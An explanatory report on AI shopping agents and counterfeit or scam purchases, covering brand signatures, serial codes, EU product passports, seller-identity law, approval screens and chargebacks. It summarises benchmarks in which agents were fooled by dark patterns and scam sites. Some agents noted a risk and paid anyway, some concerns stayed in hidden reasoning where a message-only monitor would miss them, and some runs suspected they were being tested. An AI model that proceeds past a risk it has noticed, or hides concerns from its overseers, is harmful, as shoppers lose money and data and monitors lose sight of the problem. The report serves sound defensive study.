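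In one of AP2's sample requests, a shopper asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 limit is a rule, and "close to the main stage" is a standard. For code to check the seats, someone has to turn the standard into a rule before the tickets go on sale, for example by listing acceptable sections of the hall. If a merchant is unsure whether it can meet such a request, it can require the shopper to come back and confirm.

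Kaplow's cost argument suggests that shopping decisions are worth turning into rules when they come up often. Suppose a wallet company spends $50,000 on its table of necessary data fields, after which each check costs almost nothing, while paying someone to review a purchase costs 50 cents. The table becomes cheaper after about 100,000 purchases. A large wallet company would reach that number quickly for shoes and groceries, but perhaps never for antique clocks.

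Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is fixed before or after people act. A rule can be very detailed, and more detail can make it fit its purpose better. The price floor could vary by brand, season and condition, and would then block fewer genuine sales. But even a very detailed price floor would not catch a fake that sells at the genuine price.

Another advantage of legal rules becomes a weakness against counterfeiters. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. Knowing the speed limit, for example, helps drivers stay under it, as lawmakers intend. But a counterfeiter who knows the price floor can comply with it and still sell fakes by pricing them above it.

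Courts that apply standards have evidence that a shopping agent lacks. A judge deciding whether a trader sold genuine sneakers can order an expert examination, question the supplier and read the invoices. An agent told to "buy only genuine sneakers" has to decide before anyone examines the shoes. Replacing a rule with a standard helps if the listing contains clues that a rule would miss. Without such clues, the evidence has to come from someone who knows where the shoes were made.

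## Letting brands, marketplaces or the shopper make the judgment

The best reply to the identical-record argument is to add data that a counterfeiter can't supply. A brand knows which factory made its sneakers and which shops it supplied, so every genuine order could include a statement of those facts signed by the brand.

The brand signs a statement with a private key, a number only it knows. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Ordinary code can run this check, so a rule that demands a valid signature is a hard rule. But the check doesn't show that the shoes are genuine. For that, the shopper relies on someone at the brand to decide what deserves a signature, and on the link between the signed statement and the shoes in the box.

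### Signed lists of authorised sellers

The simplest statement is about the seller. A scheme for shopping agents could work like this:

1. The brand publishes its public key on its own website, and the shopper's wallet stores a copy.
2. For each approved shop, the brand signs a record containing the shop's identifier, the products it may sell and an expiry date.
3. When the agent places an order, the wallet checks the signature, matches the seller to the record and confirms that the brand hasn't withdrawn it.

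Online advertising has used unsigned lists of approved sellers since 2017. A website posts a file called ads.txt that names the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. In retail, many brands list their stockists on a web page for people to read. AP2 has no constraint that requires a brand's approval of the seller, so wallets and merchants would have to agree to support a new one.

A valid record proves that the brand approved the seller, but it doesn't show where a particular pair of shoes came from. An approved shop can mix fakes into its stock, or restock a counterfeit that a dishonest customer returned in place of the genuine pair. The wallet also has to confirm that the key belongs to the brand. Otherwise, the operators of us-stussy.com could publish their own key, and every signature they made with it would pass the check.

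A brand's list of genuine sellers would omit many honest shops. Reselling genuine goods is generally legal without the brand's permission, so a shop's absence from the list is weak evidence that it sells fakes. A brand may also leave out a discounter because it dislikes the low prices, so a shopper who relies on the list lets the brand limit price competition.

### Serial codes on individual units

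A serial code identifies one unit instead of a seller. Amazon's *Transparency* describes a large scheme of this kind:

1. The brand enrols a product and puts a unique code on every unit. Amazon's codes aren't sequential, so a counterfeiter can't work out the next one from the last.
2. Amazon keeps a record of each code it issues and the product it belongs to.
3. Amazon scans the code when a unit arrives at its warehouse. A seller who ships directly to customers supplies the code when confirming the order.
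4. If the code is missing or belongs to another product, the unit fails the check and Amazon blocks it.
5. After delivery, the buyer can scan an Amazon-issued code with an app. This doesn't work for brands that use their own serial codes.

The protection starts only after a product passes a review of how reliably the brand applies its codes. As of May 2026, Amazon reported more than 90,000 enrolled brands and 2.7 billion verified units, and the scheme covered its stores in ten countries. Brands pay one to five cents per code, which is trivial for $199 sneakers.

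An agent benefits from these checks without seeing a code, because they happen in the warehouse or between order and shipment. They also address the problem of shared product pages.

Copied codes are one way to defeat such a scheme. A counterfeiter can photograph a real code and print it on many fakes. If the system accepts each code only once, the first unit to use the code passes and the rest fail, even if one of the rest is the genuine unit. Where nobody but the buyers scans the codes, copies are easier to hide. Suppose each buyer has a 5% chance of scanning, and the system raises an alarm when two people scan the same code. With n copies, the chance of an alarm is

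1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the copying is noticed is 96% for 100 copies of one code but only 9% for ten. A counterfeiter with ten genuine codes could therefore print each one ten times, and the copying of any one code would probably go unnoticed.

A genuine code can also end up on a fake item. A counterfeiter might buy a real pair of shoes, move its label to a fake pair, and sell the real one on a site that doesn't check codes. When a seller ships directly, Amazon receives the code but never sees the shoes. In a comment on Stockman's seller guide, *Amazon Transparency Codes*, a reader complained that the app had called a code valid without showing which product it belonged to, so the code could have come from anything. This is one person's experience, but it shows why scan results should name the product.

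The scheme can't verify products that brands haven't enrolled or units sold on other marketplaces. It also rejects genuine products made for another country's store, so a valid code shows that the brand intended the unit for this market, not only that the unit is genuine. One seller complained on Amazon's forum about "rogue sellers" who get code requirements added to the listings of brands they only resell.

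### The EU's digital product passports

A digital product passport is an online record about a product, such as what it contains and how to repair it. The EU is introducing passports mainly to support recycling, repair and legal compliance, but a shopping agent could read them too. The European Commission's *Digital Product Passport* (2026), a set of frequently asked questions, describes the process:

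1. The business that places the product on the EU market enters the data that the law requires. It stores the passport itself or pays a service provider to do so, and a third party keeps a backup.
2. The business registers the product's unique identifier in a central EU registry, which links the identifier to the passport.
3. The business puts a QR code or similar marker on the product, its packaging or its documents.
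4. Online marketplaces show the passport on the product page, where a shopper or agent can read it before buying.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026), a business must prove its identity with a certified electronic seal or a similar credential before it can register anything, and must do so again at least every three years. This makes it harder for an anonymous counterfeiter to register a false passport.

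The registry's software then checks the structure of the data but not whether it is true. The European Commission states in the regulation that these automatic checks are not proof of compliance, and it leaves national market surveillance authorities to check the data's accuracy. Businesses generally don't need an outside body to certify what they enter, though the Commission may require it for some data in particular product groups. A passport that describes a bag as leather is therefore still the maker's own claim. It is more useful than the same claim in a listing because an identified business made it and can face penalties if it is false.

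Passports should help more with misdescribed goods than with counterfeits. If a retailer lists a jacket as wool and the maker's passport lists it as polyester, software can compare the two fields. But a counterfeiter can copy the QR code from a genuine jacket, and scanning the copy opens the genuine passport.

The risk from copying depends partly on whether a passport covers a model, a batch or a single item. A model-level passport is the same for every unit, so it can't distinguish one jacket from another. An item-level passport at least allows someone to notice the same identifier in two places. In June, the online retailers' association Ecommerce Europe asked for "flexible granularity" in clothing passports (Singsit, 2026, *Ecommerce Europe urges flexible product passport rules for apparel brands*). If the final rules allow model-level passports, those passports will do little to expose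 copies.

By December 2026 most digital product passports had yet to be created, although the system for them existed. The registry opened on 20 July with a testing environment, according to the EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026). Abrosimov (2026), in *Snart må industrien vise frem et eget pass*, dates the last of the technical standards to 16 September and warns that very few companies are ready.

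The first deadline is 18 February 2027. It covers batteries for electric vehicles, e-bikes and e-scooters, as well as certain industrial batteries. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026) reports that the official guidance lists 71 pieces of information, some of them optional. The European Commission plans to adopt rules for textiles in 2027, furniture in 2028, and mattresses and electronics in 2029, although it may decide that some of these products don't need a passport. Food and medicines are outside the main framework. The Commission expects customs officers to get an automatic link to the registry around 2029.

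An agent therefore can't demand a passport for sneakers yet, but from February it could demand one for an e-bike battery bought in the EU. A missing passport would then be a good reason to refuse the battery, unless the battery was already on the market before the deadline.

### Linking the signature to the shoes

All these schemes have to connect a record that anyone can copy to an object that nobody can sign directly. A chip attached to the object makes copying harder. A reader sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns an answer computed with a secret key that never leaves it. Recording one answer doesn't help a counterfeiter, because the next check uses a different number. Someone can still move the chip to a fake, unless the chip is destroyed when it's removed.

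Someone also has to scan the chip or code with the shoes in hand, which an agent can't do. A warehouse could scan a pair, reserve it for the order and sign a statement that the pair passed the brand's check. An AP2 constraint could then require that statement before payment. A marketplace that ships from its own warehouses could offer this more easily than a seller who packs orders at home, because the home seller would be vouching for their own shoes.

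The benefit also depends on how many genuine goods carry unit codes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listings are fake, and a rule requires a valid unit code. If 10% of the fakes and 60% of the genuine listings pass, 5 fakes and 570 genuine listings remain, so the share of fakes falls from 5% to 0.9%. The shopper loses access to 380 genuine listings, four times as many as under the price floor in the earlier example. But counterfeiters can't get past this rule just by raising their prices, because each fake still needs a valid code.

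### What a marketplace can see

Marketplaces can vet sellers using evidence that never reaches an agent, such as a seller's other accounts, its suppliers' invoices, and complaints from earlier buyers. Marketplaces that store the goods can also open the boxes to inspect them.

Amazon says it verifies every new seller, scans billions of attempted changes to product pages each day, and works with accredited laboratories to check whether products meet safety rules. It says it seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025 and blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews. These are Amazon's own counts of what it caught. A rise in seizures could mean that detection improved or that more fakes arrived, so it is hard to use the total to estimate the risk on an ordinary order.

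Vetted sellers have sold fakes. Sellers with working Amazon accounts sold counterfeit CeraVe, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal. Amazon blocked the accounts and refunded the customers once the products proved inauthentic, but by then at least one customer had received a fake.

A marketplace also has a financial incentive to vet less. Vetting costs money, and the marketplace usually earns a commission on each sale, including a counterfeit one if nobody complains. Legal penalties, refunds and lost reputation give it reasons to vet more, but the AliExpress case showed that a platform can run a check without making it effective.

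### Seller identity under the INFORM Consumers Act

Since 27 June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to find out who their larger sellers are. It covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods on one marketplace within 12 months and receives at least $5,000 from those sales. According to the FTC's guide to the law, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank account, tax number and contact details, and another ten to verify them. Sellers must confirm the information every year, and the marketplace must suspend those who don't provide it.

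If a seller's annual revenue on the marketplace reaches $20,000, shoppers are entitled to its name, physical address and a way to contact it, though sellers who work only from home can withhold their street address. The marketplace may put these details in the order confirmation instead of on the product page, so an agent checking the seller before paying may not find them.

A seller must meet both thresholds to count as "high-volume." The law doesn't cover someone who sells 199 pairs of fake sneakers at $199 each and takes in $39,601, because they are one sale short of 200. Sales of used goods and sales on other marketplaces don't count toward the thresholds.

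The FTC announced its first case under the INFORM Consumers Act, a settlement with Temu, on 5 September 2025, more than two years after the law took effect. Senators Durbin and Cassidy (2025) had written to the agency in August to ask how it was enforcing the Act. Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act* reports allegations that Temu failed to disclose sellers' identities clearly or give shoppers the required way to report suspicious activity. The penalty was $2 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty*.

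Even perfect compliance with the law would establish only who the seller is. A counterfeiter can comply by providing a real name, bank account and tax number. Verifying identity can still deter fraud, because a brand can sue a named seller and a marketplace can recognise one who returns after a ban. The deterrent is weaker when the seller is abroad or opened the account with documents from someone recruited to provide them. A shopping agent should therefore treat "verified seller" as a reason to expect some accountability, but as very little evidence that the shoes are genuine.

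### What an approval screen shows

If neither the brand nor the marketplace can vouch for an offer, the shopper can decide instead. On AP2's trusted surface, the shopper sees the content of the mandates that the agent drafted. For the $199 sneakers, this might be the product's title, the quantity, the total, the merchant and the card.

Every item on that screen can be accurate even if the agent was deceived earlier. Suppose a false review led the agent to reject the same sneakers at $139 from another permitted shop. The screen correctly shows $199, but it has no field for the offers the agent rejected or why. It also doesn't show the description the agent relied on, the business behind a marketplace, or any personal data the agent already typed into a form.

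Approval works well when the shopper already knows the relevant fact. Shoppers can easily spot the wrong size, an unwanted second item or a total far above what they meant to spend. They are less able to judge a counterfeit sold through a copied product page, because they see less of the listing than the agent did.

In unattended purchases, this check comes even earlier, before the agent has chosen a product. AP2 recommends limiting how long the mandates for these purchases last, notifying shoppers of activity and letting them manage active mandates. A notification may let the shopper stop the next purchase, but it arrives after the current one has gone through.

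### People supervising an agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether human supervision protects an agent from manipulative pages. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the buttons and menus a person would use.) They built a separate website for each of 16 dark patterns, with tasks such as buying a product or subscribing to a video channel.

In the first phase, six agents attempted all 16 tasks, and none explicitly recognised more than six of the patterns. Recognising a pattern didn't always help an agent avoid it. When one site added an extra item to the cart, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

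The second phase involved 22 people with an average age of 31. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, so about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

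People avoided the 16 patterns 72% of the time when alone and 85% when supervising, on a simple average. Most of the difficulty came from the five patterns that had made Operator stop and ask.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected options | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose data or accept messages | 25% | 50% |
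| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 patterns | 90% | 98% |

Operator avoided the other 11 patterns by itself, so the 98% mostly reflects the agent's choices. The five patterns on which it asked for a decision are a better test of approval. On those, supervisors avoided the trap only 54% of the time on average, though this was still better than the 33% they managed alone.

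Supervision raised the avoidance rate for ten patterns, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, apparently including the four that did not change. With about 11 people per result, a difference such as 40% versus 25% could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement came from supervisors abandoning tasks. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and stopping counted as avoiding the pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. A shopper who does the same avoids the harm but doesn't complete the purchase.

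Supervising the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. One said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and thirteen had to guess why it had chosen something.

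These results come from recordings of an agent released in early 2025, so supervisors couldn't ask it questions. A newer agent might explain itself better or ask at better moments. The participants also knew they were in a study, so they may have paid more attention than someone approving a tenth grocery order on a phone.

Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals". They recommend showing which parts of a page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. One participant wanted the agent's top three choices rather than one. A shopper shown three offers might see the $139 sneakers, unless the deceived agent had already dropped them.

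Software could fill in some of this information without relying on the agent. A wallet could show the seller's legal name from the marketplace's records, the lowest price for the same barcode, every personal detail the agent submitted, and whether a brand's signature was valid. The shopper would then judge evidence from several parties, not just the agent's summary of a seller's page.

### The five harms under each measure

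Single-use card numbers, fixed lists of data fields and price benchmarks can work alongside certification, vetting and approval. The table covers only what those three measures can add.

| Harm | Certification | Marketplace vetting | Shopper approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit or misdescribed goods | Removes unapproved sellers and units without valid codes; exposes listings that contradict a maker's data | Removes known offenders and fakes found by inspection | Removes visible mismatches, such as the wrong model or size |
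| Overpaying | Helps match identical products, but may exclude cheaper genuine sellers | Can remove false former prices and duplicate listings | Removes prices the shopper already knows are too high |
| Subscription traps and extras | Removes little unless someone certifies the payment terms | Can ban hidden renewals and pre-ticked extras | Removes extras and renewals that the screen displays |
| Leaked personal data | Removes little, since an approved seller can ask for too much | Can stop sellers from adding their own questions | Removes unnecessary disclosures only if the shopper sees them before the agent submits them |
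| Misinformed choices | Corrects false claims about certified facts and official sellers | Removes some fake reviews and false listings on that marketplace | Removes only errors the shopper can recognise |
| **Who makes the judgment** | The brand, the maker or an independent laboratory | The marketplace's staff and its automated systems | The shopper, often using information the agent selected |

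## How well models judge when the rules run out

Brands, marketplaces and shoppers can't examine every offer, so the agent's model has to judge some of them itself. Suppose a shop asks for a deposit to a private bank account, and the shopper's wallet has a spending cap but no allowlist. To avoid a loss, the model has to notice the private account, conclude that the offer is probably a scam, and refuse to pay. A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another, so a test that only checks whether it recognizes scams can make an agent look much safer than it is.

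### Six models on 363 scam sites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested all three abilities on copies of real scams. They collected 88,009 web addresses reported by victims, watchdogs and authorities, recovered the pages they could, and rebuilt 363 sites with working forms and checkouts. The sites were in 26 languages and included fake shops, pet sellers, investment schemes and phishing pages. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites the same way to identify any model that avoided scams by refusing everything.

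Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying a course. The researchers counted it as deceived if the site's log showed that it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password, regardless of what it told the user. In a separate run, they asked the agents directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised the scam when asked | Completed legitimate tasks | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked |
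|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 96% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

Recognising scams and avoiding them were different skills. DeepSeek recognised 98% of the scams when asked but fell for the most, while Haiku recognised the fewest and fell for about half as many as DeepSeek. Luna's 11% makes it look slightly better than it was, since another 10% of its runs ended with neither a final step nor a warning, mostly because the agent got stuck.

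When asked, the agents also identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This doesn't prove they recognised the danger while shopping, because the question prompted them to look for a scam. On a subset of 80 sites, the models nearly always pointed to fake reviews, seals or similar signals, but they explained how the scam worked in only 33% to 51% of cases. A model that relies on such signals could miss a polished scam site or reject an honest shop whose site looks amateurish.

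Agents paid scammers much more often than they gave them secrets. They took the final step in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 31% for sellers who would never deliver and 26% for subscription traps. Half of the sites fooled no model, while the hardest fifth accounted for 67% of the deceptions. These tended to look like ordinary shops or services and ask for an ordinary payment.

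Leak rates depend heavily on the test. Agents leaked sensitive data far more often in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, so the 2% figure is not good evidence that agents protect passwords in general.

### Agents that voice suspicion and proceed

In 220 of the 492 deceptions (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk and then took the final step anyway. One agent booking a rental questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count toward the rent, but then sent the money. Another noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, but still paid.

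Agents that paid despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often cited the same request, on the grounds that the user had never agreed to the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. The problem therefore lies partly in how a model interprets its authority. A shopper could make this less ambiguous by stating that a budget doesn't authorise fees they didn't ask for.

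The shopper may never see the concern. In 164 of the 220 cases, it appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages, so a monitor that read only the messages would have missed it.

Models sometimes recognize a scam only after falling for it. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document, found a login form and submitted the user's real password. The model knew enough to avoid the trap, but only afterwards did it check the address and correctly explain that it was a lookalike and the page could be phishing.

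*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) scored recognition and action separately for 20 models, using 1,249 everyday tasks with accidental risks rather than scams. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked. That rate rose to between 27% and 40% when there was no safe way and the agent had to stop, check with the user or suggest something else. A shopping agent is in the second situation when every available pair of sneakers looks fake and it should buy nothing.

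Supervision also mattered. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases that models had handled safely and changed them so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The models then acted unsafely in 45. Unattended purchases also lack this review, although the tasks in the experiment weren't specifically about shopping.

### What a one-sentence warning does

Wu and colleagues reran the scam tasks on Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen with a one-sentence warning that the agent might meet scam sites and should check before paying or giving out details. The share of runs in which the agent was deceived fell from about 25% to under 2%. On payment tasks it fell from 34% to 2%.

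Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect. In 77 cases, a model that had previously been deceived gave a warning instead, but in 61 cases the reverse happened. The reminder to check seems to have mattered more than being told the stakes.

On the legitimate sites, the three models completed every task without the warning but only 154 of 159 with it. Qwen accounted for four of the five failures. A warning can therefore reduce false approvals, in which the agent accepts a scam, while increasing false blocks, in which it fails to complete an honest purchase.

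Which error matters more depends on how often the shopper meets scams. Suppose 1% of purchases lead to a scam site, each deception costs $200, and each false block wastes $5 of the shopper's time. Over 1,000 purchases, the warning prevents about 2.4 deceptions, saving $480, and blocks about 31 honest purchases, costing $156. If only 0.1% of purchases lead to scams, the warning saves $48 and costs about $157. It breaks even when about one purchase in 300 leads to a scam.

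That threshold is uncertain, because five failures in 159 tasks are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 7%. It is also lower when mistakes are more serious. A shopper might accept many false blocks to avoid buying one fake medicine, but prefer no warnings when buying socks from familiar shops.

Asking the model for a verdict before each payment involves the same trade-off. In the direct test, Qwen missed none of the scams but flagged five of the 53 honest sites as scams. Haiku flagged no honest sites but missed 12% of the scams. A wallet company that used such verdicts to block payments would have to choose between these two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish.

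Longer instructions can help more, but their effects vary by model. Meller reports results for eight models on 30 workplace scenarios, most of them involving threats such as phishing links and exposed passwords. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a vacuum cleaner for $149.99 from a fake Dyson shop, gave it the user's card details and congratulated the user on the discount. Without guidance, the models' safety scores ranged from 34.9% to 92.4%. With about 1,200 words of general security advice, they ranged from 94.7% to 99.3%. The test comes from 1Password, which sells a password manager and has a commercial interest in the problem. Models also earn points for warnings and refusals, so the scores don't show how often the advice would block an honest purchase.

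A phishing checklist in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* cut the share of sessions with a serious leak from 54.5% to 19.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 82.3% to 81.4% for Llama 4 Scout. In Shi and colleagues' test shop, GPT-5.1 mostly resisted misleading pop-ups and banners, but it consistently failed to notice when a link led to a different page or domain, even with explicit safety rules. It is safer to have the wallet's code check where links lead.

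### How far the ScamWorld rates apply

An allowlist would exclude many of the sites in ScamWorld, such as brand imitators, unknown investment platforms and sellers who want money sent to a private account. For a shopper who uses an allowlist, the results on non-delivery and subscription traps are the most relevant, because a permitted seller could use the same methods. But those rates come from scam websites, not from dishonest sellers on a familiar marketplace.

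Every site also displayed a decisive warning sign before the final step. Wu and colleagues ensured this because it would be unfair to expect an agent to detect something the page didn't show. For about half of the scams, the recovered pages already showed at least part of the sign. The researchers added it to the rest, based on how such frauds are known to work. The test therefore measures how well models use available evidence, not how often that evidence appears in real scams.

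Most of the models were the smaller versions in their families, and each attempted each task once. No people took the test, so there is no human rate to compare with. Each run started with the agent already on the site, so the rates are per scam encountered, not per purchase. In some runs, including 70% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, the agent's output mentioned a suspicion that it was in a test. Excluding all such runs changed no model's rate by more than eight percentage points.

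### Larger models as business buyers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including some of the largest, as managers of simulated online shops. Each model completed five one-year simulations, buying stock from a list of 576 suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. Some inflated prices or charged false membership fees, while others delivered defective goods or less than the buyer ordered.

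Every model lost some money to fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th of 18 on the share of its spending that went to fraudulent suppliers. It ordered from 31.7% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on avoiding fraud but in the middle on profit.

A shopper therefore can't assume that the model best at business is also best at avoiding fraud. In this simulation, fraud cost little compared with the profits available, so a model told to finish the year with as much money as possible had limited reason to screen suppliers. The exact ranking is also unreliable, because a few orders could change it. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the share lost to fraud across the five runs was larger than the average share lost.

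### What each scam costs under a cap

A spending cap and a model's judgment limit different parts of the loss. The cap limits how much a deception can cost, and the model determines how often it happens. If d is the chance that a scam deceives the agent and each deception costs the full cap of C dollars, the expected loss per scam encountered is

d × C

With a $200 cap, the rates in ScamWorld give an expected loss of $22 for Luna (0.11 × $200) and $70 for DeepSeek (0.35 × $200). Lowering the cap to $50 reduces these losses to $5.50 and $17.50. Improving the model also reduces the expected loss. For the three models given the warning, the rate on payment scams fell from 34% to 2%, which would reduce the expected loss under a $200 cap from $68 to $4.

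The $22 and $70 are illustrations, because few scams involve exactly $200. An $8 scam can take only $8, and the cap blocks a $240 scam. The rates also include scams designed to steal passwords rather than money. For payment scams alone, the average rate across the six models was 28%, or $56 per scam. Estimating the loss per purchase also requires multiplying by the chance of meeting a scam. At one scam in every 100 purchases, $22 to $70 per scam becomes 22 to 70 cents per purchase.

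This sum doesn't work for leaked data, because a spending cap doesn't limit the harm from a leak. At a 2% rate, 1,000 encounters with sites that ask for passwords, card details or wallet access would produce about 20 leaks, but multiplying 20 by $200 wouldn't give the damage. One stolen identity number might never be used, while another might let a criminal take out a loan in the shopper's name. A thief can also use stolen card details outside the wallet that enforces the cap, or sell the same data to several buyers. The sum also omits later subscription charges, unless the cap covers them.

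### Whether newer models will solve the problem

There is good evidence that newer models make fewer of these mistakes, which supports the case for relying on better models. In the steered marketplace that Li and colleagues built, each generation from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase more often than the last. Meller found a similar trend on security threats. Without guidance, the safety score rose from 37.9% for GPT-4.1 to 81.0% for GPT-5.2, and from 34.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 75.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

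More reasoning helped the newer models in Li and colleagues' marketplace, but older studies had found the opposite or no trend. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (the units of text a model processes), the success rate of dark patterns rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, the model closed a pop-up for an air fryer under both limits. With the smaller limit, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing, but with the larger one, it later took the advertisement as a clue that the product was worth buying. This may have been a weakness of earlier models, although the two teams tested different kinds of manipulation.

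*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 328 risky tasks. The models recognised over 98% of the risks in abstract descriptions and an average of 78.2% in detailed records of an agent's actions. But when they acted in the same situations themselves, they behaved safely only 13.3% of the time. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models.

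That experiment probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers chose situations in which agents had already behaved dangerously, so low scores for action were likely. Every case in the recognition tests was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action using a short abstract description, the average rate of safe behaviour rose from 14% to 69% across eight models. So some of the improvement people expect from better models may be available now, if a model checks each payment separately from the shopping.

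Newer models aren't always better, however. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided fraudulent suppliers better than the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at this than most of the models it outearned. Scammers can also use better models to write more convincing pages, so even if agents are deceived less often on a fixed set of sites, they may not be deceived less often on the web.

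### Scams that leave no sign on the page

However good a model becomes, it can't identify a scam from a page that is identical to an honest one. If h is the share of scams with no usable sign, and d is the chance that a scam with a sign deceives the agent, an agent that buys whenever it sees nothing wrong is deceived at a rate of

h + (1 − h)d

If half of all scams left no sign, the share that fooled Luna would rise from 11% to 55.5%, and the share that fooled DeepSeek from 35% to 67.5%. Even a model that caught every sign would fall for 50%. With a $200 cap, it would still lose $100 per scam on average.

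The true share is unknown, but it is probably below half for scams like those in ScamWorld, because some of the recovered pages were incomplete and the originals may have shown more. In 817 of the 1,700 runs that ended in a warning, the agent also stopped before the decisive sign appeared, so it had found some other reason for suspicion. The share could be close to 100% for a counterfeiter who adds an offer to an accurate product page on a marketplace.

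An agent could identify some of these sellers from problems after delivery, but only if it can tell which seller caused them. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, 53.4% of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers was spent on defective goods. No message identified which supplier had sent a bad batch, and 943 of the 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers were for items the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier more than once. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of deals late in the year than early on. A shopping agent that never learns the handbag was fake could likewise buy from the same seller again.

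An agent could also look for evidence elsewhere before it pays, for example by searching for complaints about the seller, but it has to decide to do so. Wu and colleagues let Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash use a search engine and services that check websites, and neither model used them in any of 100 runs.

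## What refunds and dispute rights recover

Some deceptions will get past the payment rules, the brand's signature and the agent's judgment. If shoppers could always get their money back, the losses would be little more than an inconvenience.

But a refund can shift a loss to someone else. If a signature check blocks the purchase of a fake pair of $199 sneakers, nobody loses anything. If the fake arrives and the shopper's bank refunds the $199 after the counterfeiter has vanished, a bank or marketplace bears the loss and may pass it on through higher fees. The purchase is undone only if the shopper returns the shoes and the seller returns the money, and even then someone has paid for postage and spent time on the complaint.

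### How a card dispute works

A card payment involves the shopper's bank, which issued the card, and the merchant's bank, which collects the money. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them and sets the rules for reversing a payment, known as a chargeback:

1. The shopper reports the charge to the card issuer, usually after asking the merchant for a refund.
2. The issuer files a chargeback under one of the network's categories, such as fraud, goods not received or goods not as described. This claims the money back from the merchant's bank.
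3. The merchant's bank takes the money from the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery record.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

If the merchant has disappeared, its bank normally bears the loss. Private card network rules provide for chargebacks, which are separate from the shopper's legal rights. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the networks voluntarily give American cardholders more protection than federal law requires and recover the cost through fees on merchants. The association, which represents retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins, that lack these protections.

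### Unauthorised charges and faulty goods

A shopper can lose a claim that a payment was unauthorised and still win a claim that the goods were counterfeit, even on the same purchase. The first claim depends on who had permission to pay, and the second on whether the merchant supplied what it agreed to sell.

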